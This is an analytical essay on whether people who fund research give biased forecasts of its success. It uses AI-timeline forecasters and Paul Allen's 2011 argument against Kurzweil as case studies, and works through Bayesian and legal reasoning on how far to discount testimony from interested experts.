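# Do the people who fund research give biased forecasts of when it will succeed?

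## What does it mean for a stake to distort a forecast?

People who pay for research often forecast publicly when it will succeed, and governments, companies and students choosing a field plan around those dates. They are usually well informed, because they have spent years talking to the scientists they fund. They also tend to have money or reputation at stake, as their critics are quick to point out. This worry applies to any technology that takes decades to build. It comes up often with artificial intelligence, where a few donors and foundations have both funded work on the technology's risks and published their own forecasts of when it will arrive.

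Suppose a donor has spent thirty years paying biologists to work out, cell by cell, how a severed spinal cord might regrow. A journalist asks how soon paralysed people will walk again by any route, whether regrown nerves, electronic implants or something nobody has tried yet. The donor says around 2060. That may be a sober judgement based on how hard the biology is. But an implant that worked in 2035 would make thirty years of grants look unnecessary, so the donor would surely prefer not to believe in one. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, was in a similar position. He paid for brain research and doubted in print that human-level AI was close.

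### Dates and probabilities

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive, given as a single date or as probabilities over many dates. A forecaster who names one year often means the median, the date by which the technology is as likely as not to have arrived, but listeners tend to take it as a deadline.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting early dates, publishes a full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed it in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026). The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who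 concluded "no idea when it will happen" would have understood the forecast better than one who concluded "4 years".

Confusing a most likely year with a median can make forecasters appear to have changed their minds. Kokotajlo's group built its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, around a year it thought among the most likely. Newspapers later compared that year with the group's newer medians and reported a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tried to correct this mistake. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the rest of the apparent delay came from comparing two different measures. A motive for changing the forecast could therefore explain at most the shift in his median.

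Giving two points on the distribution avoids some of this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting its survey of AI experts as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A median would hide the 55-year gap between those dates, which is most of the useful information in the forecast.

A date also depends on how the forecaster defines the event and what they assume. Until mid-2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, while some of the authors assumed that they didn't. The group announced in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its future dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Two honest people can give dates years apart because they differ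 on an assumption like this. Likewise, the spinal-cord donor might give a date for regrowing nerves when the journalist had asked about any route, and the forecast could then look slanted because it was for a different event.

### What a funder can gain or lose

A stake is anything a forecaster gains or loses depending on which forecast people believe or which one comes true. People can believe a forecast that turns out to be wrong, so an investor who plans to sell shares next month profits if buyers expect the research to succeed soon, even if it doesn't. An investor who will hold the shares for twenty years needs the research to succeed.

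A funder who owns shares in the companies now leading a field has reason to hope for an early date. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), if AI takes longer to develop, a slump is more likely to crash the valuations of today's AI companies, and rivals are more likely to overtake them. But a later date is better for money that a funder has yet to give away. Forethought expects that if AI research became fully automatic by the end of 2027, the people working on AI safety would be fairly rich from their AI investments but would probably fail to spend most of the money usefully in time. With a later arrival, they could start organisations and train researchers first, and their resources would grow. Effective altruism, the movement from which much of this money comes, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply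 its resources by between two and six.

A funder who has not yet taken a public position has a reputational reason to give a late or vague date. Ord warns that when a named year passes without incident, the public may write off the people who named it and the community around them. A forecast of 2070 avoids that risk for a long time. Once funders have taken a position, they have a reason to give a date that agrees with it, which is early if they have spent years warning that the technology is close and late if they have called it remote.

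Whether past grants are worth more if a technology arrives early or late depends on what they funded. New research fields and doctoral training take years to produce results, so a funder who has paid for them has reason to hope the technology arrives late. Ord estimates that even a book needs about five years to have a real effect. Detailed plans that rely on existing techniques are worth most if the technology comes soon. The spinal-cord donor has reason to hope both that the technology arrives late and that no other approach succeeds first, since the grants keep their full value only if none does.

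Whether a funder gains from an early or a late date can also depend on the kind of influence they have. A funder who backs candidates for state office, hoping that they will rise, has to wait until the 2030s or 2040s to benefit. One who is friends with current ministers and laboratory directors probably gains from an early date, because by 2035 other people may hold those posts and other companies may lead.

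Finally, a funder has a stake in the cause itself. Causes compete for staff and money, and a danger sixty years away struggles to attract either. Anyone who wants the cause to come first would therefore welcome a forecast that the danger will arrive soon.

These interests can pull the same funder toward both earlier and later forecasts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, decided to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, who then led its work on the subject, explained the decision in two posts. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that philanthropy is at its best when it gives steady, long-term support to growing fields, which is necessarily slow work. If advanced AI arrived very early, there would be little time for it. But he also wrote that a philanthropist should treat a twenty-year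 window as "urgent", and that if the chance of arrival within it were negligible, AI would still be a focus area but a lower priority. The most convenient date was therefore soon enough to make AI a top priority but late enough for slow grants to produce results. Someone who knew only his job could have predicted a bias toward either earlier or later dates.

The number that mattered was also a probability, not a median. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. By transformative AI he meant, roughly, AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He called the 10% view moderately robust, was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%, and said he needed the 10% view to rank the cause as high as he did. A person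 can hold that view and still have a median late in the century. The view is also hard to prove wrong, because a forecaster who puts the chance at exactly 10% gives a 90% chance that 2036 will pass without transformative AI.

A funder can also act on an early date without believing it. It may concentrate on early scenarios because the world would be least prepared for them, much as a household insures against a fire it does not expect. A grant list weighted towards early arrival is therefore poor evidence of the funder's median forecast.

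### Wrong, biased, and biased by the stake

The signed error of a forecast is the actual date minus the forecast date. If the donor says 2060 and paralysed people walk in 2050, the signed error is −10 years, and the forecast was ten years too late. A positive error means the forecast was too early.

A single forecast can be inaccurate, but bias is a property of many forecasts, whose errors lean in one direction on average. Suppose a forecaster predicts four successes, and they arrive 12 years late, 11 years early, 9 years late and 10 years early. These forecasts are very inaccurate, but their errors average zero. If another forecaster's four successes arrive 4, 5, 3 and 4 years late, those forecasts are far more accurate but biased towards dates that are too early.

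Forecasters can be biased in this way regardless of what they hope will happen. Karnofsky suspected that AI researchers answering surveys might extrapolate from past progress and overlook how fast people and money were flowing into the field, which would make their predicted dates too late. He also suspected that they might underrate the difficulty of fields they did not know, which would make the dates too early. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) likewise separates biases that come from faulty thinking from those that come from preferring a particular result.

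To say that a stake distorted a forecast is therefore to make a claim about a comparison. Write F for the date the donor states, F₀ for the date the same donor would have stated on the same evidence with nothing to gain or lose, and T for the date when the technology arrives. Then

T − F = (T − F₀) + (F₀ − F).

The left side is the signed error. T − F₀ is the error the donor would have made without the stake, and F₀ − F is the part due to the stake. Say the donor would have answered 2050 without the stake and answers 2060 with it. If the cure comes in 2040, the stake doubles the error from −10 years to −20. If it comes in 2065, the stake cuts the error from +15 years to +5. The stake distorts the donor's judgement equally in both cases, even though it makes the forecast more accurate in the second.

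So a forecast's accuracy alone can't establish whether a stake distorted it. Nobody observes F₀, and nobody observes T until the technology arrives. Honest forecasts also change a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that an AI company would rather keep than all its human programmers, which moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. If a stake shifted a forecast by a year, the shift would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary changes of that size.

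A stake can affect a forecast date in three ways. In a strategic forecast, the donor believes 2050 but says 2060 to influence other people. In motivated reasoning, the donor weighs the evidence to favor the answer they want, usually without noticing, and sincerely believes 2060. In a selection effect, a group's dates lean one way because of who joined or who was listened to, even though no member has distorted their own beliefs.

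Selection doesn't fit the equation well, because each member's F equals their F₀ and only the group is slanted. It also seems to be the suspicion that AI forecasters voice most readily. Karnofsky worried that the people who answer surveys about advanced AI are unusually enthusiastic about it. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, recalls that in 2021 he was discounting the views of people in AI and AI safety because he thought their field selected for short timelines. His own median was 2060 at the time and 2035 by January 2026.

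### Why a funder's date matters more than most

A biased forecast from a commentator misleads some readers, but one from a funder also misdirects money and staff. Karnofsky's 10% forecast, for example, was directly tied to his plan to put more senior staff time into AI that year than into any other focus area.

Grantees may then repeat the date. *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, a post by the funder Open Philanthropy, reports that when staff remark that some activity would be good, a grantee occasionally responds with a major proposal to do it, even when the grantee thinks it's a bad idea. By default, staff also hear little criticism, because applicants fear losing funding. The post doesn't mention forecasts, but a grantee that will change its plans to please a funder might well adjust a date.

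In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), a researcher from a group that Open Philanthropy funded recalls asking one of the funder's staff what they believed about some question. The staff member declined to answer, so that grantees would not fit their own beliefs to the funder's. The researcher thought that some communities still deferred heavily, and guessed that they did so more because Open Philanthropy's staff had a reputation for thinking well than because they controlled grants. If that is right, these communities would still echo many of the funder's beliefs even if it never rewarded agreement or withheld money over disagreement.

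Echo also makes agreement weaker evidence. If ten grantees all name the same decade, their answers may amount to little more than one independent opinion, and a funder who consults them to check its own date will find it confirmed. In 2016, Karnofsky listed among his reservations the risk that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his views in an "echo chamber". Some forecasters try to reduce this problem by publishing a number that mostly leaves out other people's views. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* does this to avoid "deference cascades", and adds that including those views would make the distribution a bit wider and its median later.

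## Was Paul Allen's long timeline shaped by the research he funded?

In October 2011 Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that machines would not overtake people for a very long time, because this would first require a deep understanding of human thought, which comes slowly. By then, Allen had given about $200 million to an institute that studies the brain.

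The title was a reply to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The singularity is the point at which ever-smarter machines surpass all human abilities, after which nobody can predict what will happen. Kurzweil expected computers to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to follow by 2045. Allen and Greaves believed that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near. They gave no median date and no probabilities, so their timeline amounts to some time after 2100, perhaps long after.

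### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's dates came largely from exponential trends, such as the growth of computing power. Allen and Greaves replied that faster computers aren't enough, because someone also has to produce the software for a mind. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they argued that researchers could get that software by working out how the brain produces thought, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

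Allen and Greaves believed that scientists had barely begun to understand the brain and would have to speed up enormously to finish in time. But brain science progresses unevenly. Discoveries such as neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself, arrive unpredictably and make researchers rethink what they had considered settled. The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so each new level of understanding takes more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this growing difficulty the "complexity brake".

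They compared copying a brain to simulating a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let a programmer simulate its flight, because the diagram leaves out how the parts work together. They added that researchers had tried hundreds of times to link simulated neurons and had always found that they needed to know what the neurons did. They also expected the same brake to slow AI research aimed at building a mind from scratch, and called existing AI "narrow, rigid, and brittle" (quoted in Innovation Toronto).

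AI Impacts judged that the article gives too little support for its main claims, which people with at least as much expertise dispute. Even if progress is slow and has far to go, that doesn't establish how far it will get by 2045. The argument leaves a wide range of dates open, and a forecaster's preferences could easily affect the choice among them.

### Does copying a brain require understanding it?

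The economist Robin Hanson replied the same month in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thought the bird comparison was confused, because a detailed enough simulation of a bird's body would fly whether or not its programmer understood flight. A programmer who understands flight knows which details are safe to leave out, but one with enough computing power can include them all. For the same reason, people can replay a song without understanding it. Hanson expected computing power to grow enough within a century to simulate whole brains this way. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, also objected that scanning lets people model systems they don't understand.

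Hanson had made a more careful version of this case that January, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*. He argued that the brain's job is to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, and that it does this reliably despite most of the physical activity in its cells. People can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a mild dose of a drug. About 200,000 people already used artificial ears, which don't reproduce all the physics of real ones. Hanson concluded that an engineer copying a brain would need decent models of how each type of cell processes signals, but no theory of how the whole brain works.

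Hanson was answering Timothy B. Lee, a technology writer who doubted that anyone could ever copy a brain in software. Lee's *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* argued that one computer can imitate another only because people designed the original and specified which details matter. The brain has no such specification, so anyone imitating it would have to guess what to leave out, and small errors would grow, as they do in weather forecasts. Hanson answered that an engineer need only identify the brain's key signals and how each part turns inputs into outputs. Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, pointed out that this means understanding the brain in some detail. Hanson limited the requirement to models of each cell type only after this objection. Lee seems right that some understanding is needed, but Hanson requires much less than the deep science of cognition that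 Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book he was attacking. He mainly disputed how intricate the brain is. The genome contains the instructions for growing a brain and compresses to roughly 50 million bytes, so Kurzweil concluded that much of the brain must repeat the same patterns. He also said he didn't want to copy a brain blindly, but wanted researchers to learn how its parts process information and use those methods in AI. Kurzweil agreed with Allen that brain science mattered but disagreed about how fast it would progress.

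### What Allen stood to gain

Allen founded the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle in 2003 with $100 million, and later gave it $100 million more. In March 2012, five months after the article, he pledged another $300 million over four years. The Allen Institute called his $500 million total one of the largest philanthropic commitments ever made to neuroscience. Xconomy's *Paul Allen's Big Bet* (2012) reports that at the press conference, Allen described brains as "many magnitudes more advanced" than any computer software. In 2014 he opened a second institute, for artificial intelligence, led by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni.

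These gifts suggest a motive for the late date, because they gave Allen a reason to prefer the view that machine intelligence must wait for a detailed science of the brain. By paying for that science, he would be central to one of the biggest changes in history if the view was right, but marginal to it if engineers could manage without the science, however good his scientists were.

Allen's critics in October 2011 don't seem to have claimed that the research he funded shaped his timeline. Hanson and the few people who commented under his post criticised only Allen's argument. In the LessWrong discussion of *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter did discount Hanson's view, writing that everyone already knew he favoured the singularity, so his arguing for it told them nothing. Another replied that this was a "fully general counterargument", since people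 can say it about any argument by anyone with a known position. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentions Allen's institute and his quarrel with Kurzweil in the same sentence but doesn't connect them. The suspicion about Allen is therefore a hypothesis that fits his circumstances but still has to be tested.

Allen probably had less at stake than that explanation implies. Hanson's method of copying brains would not have made Allen marginal, because it needs models of every type of brain cell. The plan Allen funded in 2012 included a census of those types, according to *Allen Institutes*, a page on his website. Only AI built from scratch would have made his institute irrelevant to machine intelligence, and even then the institute would have kept its medical purpose. Allen's mother had Alzheimer's disease, and he told Xconomy that he wanted to see cures.

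The motive also explains only half of the argument. It gives Allen a reason to say that AI needs brain science, but his late date comes from the claim that brain science is slow. A patron who wanted to look important might just as well have said that his institute would explain how the brain works by 2035 and that intelligent machines would follow. The complexity brake implies that his own $200 million would buy slower progress than he might have hoped. That idea can still appeal to a patron, because it excuses meagre results and justifies further giving. But nobody who knew only about the institute could have predicted whether Allen would forecast fast or slow progress.

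### Would he have said it anyway?

If Allen already believed that the brain was extraordinarily complex and that AI was far off, that belief may have led him to fund the research, rather than the funding shaping the belief. He said in 2012 that the brain had always fascinated him, and that as a young programmer he had been struck by how differently it worked from a computer. But he was looking back, at an event to promote the institute, and he was describing an interest in the brain rather than a view on when AI would arrive. Without a forecast dated before 2003, which would be much better evidence, it remains uncertain whether the belief or the funding came first.

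His hopes for AI are easier to establish, and any bias from them would have been towards an early date. Ariana Eunjung Cha (2015) writes in *Paul Allen's $500 million quest to dissect the mind* that Allen had waited for intelligent machines since he read about robots as a boy. He hoped that his two institutes would bring them sooner. He was 58 when he disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 in 2011, and a later date meant that he would probably never see them. If wishful thinking had shaped his forecast, he would more likely have agreed with Kurzweil.

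Allen also funded the rival approach, which was to build AI in software without studying neurons. One of his AI institute's first goals was a program that could pass a high-school science test. The institute opened after the article, so it can't by itself show what he wanted in 2011. But his investment company, Vulcan, had been funding Project Halo, an earlier attempt to make software answer science questions, since the early 2000s. If this approach had succeeded first, Allen could have claimed some of the credit. That weakens his motive to favor brain research but doesn't remove it, because the brain institute carried his name and received far more of his money.

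Greaves is a weaker independent check than a co-author would normally be, because he worked for Vulcan and so had a reason to agree with Allen, its owner. But he ran the company's software side, including Halo, and pessimism about AI didn't help his own field. The article shows that someone who built such systems was willing to call them brittle, though not whether he persuaded Allen or Allen persuaded him.

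The most useful comparison is with people who had no brain institute. Several of them held similar views:

- Lee's doubts about copying brains went further than Allen's, and he published them nine months earlier.
- The physicist Steve Hsu, in *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), doubted that AI would get far in the near term without using the brain as a model. He thought that copying a brain might well take more than 50 years.
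- The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, shared Kurzweil's ethics but not his technological optimism.
- Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur like Allen, bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no computer would pass for human before 2030.

None of these people is a neuroscientist, and there is less evidence from neuroscientists without a stake. SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) reports that a typical neuroscientist would say the understanding needed to build a mind is at least a century away. This is a blogger's impression of what neuroscientists would say, and the blogger agreed with Allen that this understanding had to come first.

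Allen's date was still late compared with survey forecasts. In four polls from 2012 and 2013, cited in the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, respondents gave even odds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040 to 2050. AGI is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable mental work about as well as people. It could arrive well before the singularity that Allen and Greaves were discussing, so the gap of 50 years or more exists partly because the forecasts concern different events. The individual sceptics show that Allen's reasoning was nonetheless fairly common among people who had no stake to protect.

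The institute may also have led Allen to forecast a later date without giving him a motive to do so. He had spent eight years paying for brain research and hearing about its difficulties. Christof Koch, the institute's chief scientific officer, told Xconomy that he expected the field to turn out like cosmology, where each advance reveals more to explore. This is nearly the same idea as the complexity brake. What Allen learned from his scientists is part of F₀, the date he would have given without a stake. It could still have made his forecast too late, because people who study the brain see its complications every day and may see little of what engineers achieve by ignoring them.

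### Kurzweil's own reasons

Anyone who discounts Allen's date because of his stake should also consider Kurzweil's stake. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack at 57. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to that loss and is certain that his father will be back soon. He has also predicted that by 2029 medicine will be extending lives faster than people age, and he takes large numbers of supplements in the meantime. Critics often accuse futurists of predicting that rescue from death will arrive within their own lifetimes, and Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an obvious target. He had also staked his reputation on his dates by publishing them in popular books.

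His wish for an early date was at least as strong as Allen's for a late one, and probably more personal. He also had reason to hope only for an early date, whereas Allen had reasons to hope for either. But a reader who rejected both forecasts because of these wishes would learn nothing about when the technology will arrive, and would still have to decide whether AI needs a science of the brain.

### How the argument has fared

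Allen and Greaves have so far done badly on that question. By late 2026, AI systems could prove new theorems and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Engineers built these systems by training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data. The networks are loosely based on biology, but nobody needed a detailed theory of the brain to make them work.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, by Kokotajlo, had already explained why this might happen. The optimist in the essay holds that the key variables are the size of a network and how long it trains, and that engineers could work out the remaining details within a few years of having enough computing power. The largest network at the time was about a thousandth the size of a human brain. Kokotajlo compared the situation to early aircraft, whose builders needed engines with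 enough power for their weight more than they needed a full account of how birds fly, the opposite of what Allen and Greaves had used birds to argue.

Their claim about the brain has held up better. The Allen Institute's *Why don’t we understand the brain?* says scientists are "still in the dark about how it works". The institute has an interest in saying so, but few neuroscientists would contradict it. Understanding of the brain came slowly, as Allen expected, but AI advanced without that understanding.

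Some researchers think brain science will still matter to AI. Web Directions' *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* summarises an interview in which Marblestone makes that case and argues for large projects to map the brain's wiring. He runs a non-profit that backs such projects, so his position is much like Allen's. If he is right, the last stage of building machines that match people at everything could take longer than recent progress suggests. The singularity hasn't happened, and Kurzweil's date for it is 19 years away. Allen's date looks much too late, but its signed error is unknown.

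Even a very large error in Allen's forecast would not show that his institute caused it. Hsu, who had no brain institute, also doubted that engineers would get far in the near term without using the brain as a model. If Hsu could underestimate AI built from scratch, given the evidence available in 2011, Allen could have done so too, whatever his stake. Allen died in 2018, before the most rapid advances, so there is no way to know whether he would have changed his mind or defended the premise even after the evidence turned against it.

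## When does a forecaster's motive justify discounting the forecast?

Hanson and Kurzweil could dispute whether AI needs a science of the brain without mentioning Paul Allen's institute. Allen's forecast of a date after 2100 is harder to judge without considering Allen himself, because no calculation in the article leads to it. A reader who accepts the date is partly trusting him, so any reason he had to prefer a late one is relevant.

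### Arguments and testimony

The critic Samuel Johnson distinguished argument from testimony at a gathering in London in 1784. Another guest had said that he ignored the arguments of lawyers in the House of Commons because they were paid to speak. According to Boswell's *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, Johnson answered that a good argument still deserves attention, but that a listener may disregard testimony he knows somebody paid for. He compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which flies just as hard when a child shoots it.

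Logic textbooks use the term "circumstantial ad hominem" for answering people by pointing to their self-interest, and usually call it a fallacy. Treating self-interest as proof that an argument fails is a fallacy, because an author's salary doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound. But Jason (2011) explains in *Does Virtue Epistemology Provide a Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?* that in testimony the person is the evidence. Someone who asks others to accept a claim on their say-so invites questions about whether they are biased, qualified and up to date. Jason would allow only questions that bear on the claim, which include whether a witness is honest but not whether she lacks compassion.

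Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, doubts that people commit the fallacy often enough for it to deserve a name. One of his examples is a 2005 talk in which a Canadian climate scientist showed a slide saying that people with much to lose backed almost all criticisms of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested to him by email that the slide was a warning to examine those criticisms closely. The scientist agreed, but this is weak evidence of what he had meant, since Hitchcock had supplied the answer. Still, Hitchcock and Jason agree that a motive is a reason to be on guard but doesn't show that an argument is bad.

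Most published forecasts mix arguments that readers can judge for themselves with factual claims that they have to take on trust. Anyone can judge whether copying a brain is like simulating a bird, but few readers can check a claim about how past attempts to simulate neurons turned out. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls such claims "esoteric", meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. He thinks they make up a large part of most expert arguments. A reader who can't check them has to trust the expert for the premises, even when the expert explains the reasoning.

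Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records. He suspects track records are the most useful. But a technology arrives only once, so nobody has a record of predicting that arrival until it is too late to help. Interests, though, are often easy to find out. This probably explains why they get so much attention in arguments about timelines, and the attention doesn't show that they are the best evidence.

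A source's financial interest can be a good reason to discount its conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap might exist because companies mostly pay to study drugs that already look promising. Either way, a reader learns little when a company-sponsored study avoids an unfavourable conclusion, because 95% of them do.

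### How much should a motive count?

Suppose a technology will arrive either early or late, and a reader thinks the two equally likely. The reader asks a disinterested expert, who says "late" with probability 0.8 if the technology will arrive late and with probability 0.3 if it will arrive early.

Imagine 200 such cases, 100 in which the technology arrives late and 100 in which it arrives early. She says "late" in 80 of the late cases and 30 of the early ones, which makes 110 times in all, and she is right in 80 of them. Hearing "late" should therefore raise the reader's probability of late arrival from 0.5 to 80/110, or about 0.73. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence,

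P(late | "late") = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

Now suppose the reader asks an expert who gains if people expect a late arrival. He says "late" with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.7 if it isn't. Over the same 200 cases, he says "late" 95 + 70 = 165 times and is right in 95 of them, so hearing it raises the probability of late arrival only to 95/165, or about 0.58. His forecast is weaker evidence than the disinterested expert's because he would probably have said "late" even if it were false.

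The strength of a "late" forecast as evidence depends on the probability that the expert makes it when it is true, divided by the probability that the expert makes it when it is false. This ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, for the disinterested expert and 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4, for the interested one. An expert with a ratio of 1 says "late" equally often whether or not it is true, so the reader learns nothing from hearing it. Goldman uses the same test to show why agreement from people who merely repeat a guru's opinion adds nothing, since they would repeat it just as often if it were false.

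However, when the interested expert says "early", his forecast is stronger evidence than the same forecast from the disinterested expert. She says "early" in 70 of the early cases and 20 of the late ones, so her forecast raises the probability of early arrival to 70/90, or about 0.78. He says it in only 30 of the early cases and 5 of the late ones, so his forecast raises the probability to 30/35, or about 0.86.

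| Expert | Says "late" if late is true | Says "late" if early is true | Probability of late after hearing "late" | Probability of early after hearing "early" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gains from "late" | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

In the example, the effect of a motive is a matter of degree, and people seem to treat it that way too. One school of argumentation theory holds that a fallacious personal attack should not change anyone's belief at all. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* measured how far such attacks changed people's beliefs, and the results did not fit that all-or-nothing view.

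### Statements against interest

When an interested expert says "early", that is a statement against interest, and courts have long treated such statements differently from other hearsay. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is evidence of what somebody said outside court. But the American *Federal Rules of Evidence* allow an exception for a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial or property interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A report from New Jersey Courts gives the same reason for that state's rule, that people don't knowingly say things that damage themselves unless they think those things are true.

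The legal rule applies only partly to forecasts. A man who admits that he owes his neighbour £500 is in a good position to know, but a funder who admits that a rival technology will probably arrive first may be sincere and still wrong, because nobody knows the date yet. A forecast against the forecaster's own interest is good evidence of sincerity, but its accuracy also depends on how much the forecaster knows.

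The political science paper *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) builds on a 1985 model by Calvert and argues that leaders can learn something from a biased adviser that they can't learn from a neutral one. If an adviser who nearly always favours military action opposes a particular operation, that is an unusually clear warning that the operation may go badly.

Voters also appear to discount endorsements that fit a newspaper's political leaning. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat moved voters less than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper, with the same pattern in reverse for Republicans. According to the Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008), unsurprising endorsements shifted under 1% of voters' preferences, and surprising ones shifted up to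 3%. These findings are evidence about what persuades people, not about whether the surprising endorsements went to better candidates.

The extra weight given to "early" also depends on how the bias works. Suppose the interested expert forms the same opinions as the disinterested one, but half the time ignores them and says "late". He then says "late" in 90 of the late cases and 65 of the early ones, so the probability that "late" is correct is 0.58, as before. He says "early" in 35 of the early cases and 10 of the late ones, so the probability that "early" is correct is 35/45, or 0.78, the same as for the disinterested expert. That probability reaches 0.86 only if his bias makes him demand stronger evidence before saying "early".

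Motivated reasoning plausibly works like that, because weak evidence is easier to explain away than strong evidence. A spokesman who sometimes reads out his employer's line is closer to the other case. Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of bias they are dealing with, so it seems safest to give a statement against interest at least as much weight as the same statement from a disinterested expert, and to be cautious about giving it more.

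Such statements are also rare. In the original example, the interested expert says "early" in 35 of the 200 cases, while the disinterested expert says it in 90. The disinterested expert is also right more often overall, in 150 cases compared with 125, so a reader who could ask only one of them should still ask the disinterested one.

### "Of course he would say that"

Almost every expert has some stake in their subject, if only the years they have spent on it. As the LessWrong commenter who defended Hanson pointed out, you can therefore dismiss anyone's argument by saying that of course they would make it. A reader who rejected every forecast from someone with a stake in the subject would have hardly any forecasts left.

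This is a good objection to dismissing forecasts, but a weaker one to discounting them. In the example, the interested expert's "late" is still some evidence. The objection does show that motives can't help anyone choose between two forecasters whose motives are similarly strong. Goldman accepts this and notes that rival experts often both have compromising interests, but he thinks a layperson may use the information when there is a real difference between them.

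A more serious problem is that motives can be used to explain opposite forecasts. A researcher who works on AI safety benefits from alarm, and so from an early date. An AI developer might prefer a distant date, because frightened governments regulate, or an early one, because excited investors bring money. A critic can therefore find a motive for whatever date the developer gives. The same explanations would work almost unchanged for nuclear war or climate change, which suggests that they depend little on the facts of any particular case.

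A critic who chooses an expert's motive only after hearing the forecast has no reason to discount one answer more than the other. Suppose a reader knows that an expert has a stake but thinks he is equally likely to gain from saying "late" or "early". If he gains from "early", his probabilities are the mirror image of those in the example above. Averaged over both possibilities, he says "late" with probability 0.625 if late is true and 0.375 if early is true. Hearing "late" then raises the reader's probability of late arrival to 0.625, and hearing "early" raises the probability of early arrival by the same amount. The reader should trust this expert less than a disinterested one, but equally whichever answer he gives.

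A critic who hears the answer first and then supplies a motive to match will always put the probability at 0.58. That is too low on average, because the critic never notices that some answers go against the forecaster's interest and deserve 0.86.

The remedy is for the critic to predict the direction of the bias before looking at the forecast, by writing down what the forecaster stands to gain or lose, which date would serve that interest, and roughly how strong the interest is. If the date is already famous, the critic can describe the forecaster's position to somebody who hasn't heard the forecast and ask which way they would expect it to be biased. If the answer is "either", as it may well be for a funder with grants, shares and a reputation at stake, only the milder, even-handed discount is justified.

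The critic also has to apply the test to every side. Suppose a reader gives early arrival a probability of 0.5, then hears an expert who gains from "late" say "late" and another who gains equally from "early" say "early". If the experts formed their opinions independently, their statements cancel out and the probability stays at 0.5. Discounting only the first expert and treating the second as disinterested would raise it to about 0.72.

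Consulting more experts doesn't necessarily remove bias. Jason imagines a senator with no scientific training who has to vote on a carbon tax, and advises calling perhaps a dozen experts from different places instead of trying to judge two. He cites the psychologist Ilan Yaniv, who points out that averaging several estimates reduces random error. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share. Goldman worries that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to protect its funding.

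### Back towards the earlier view

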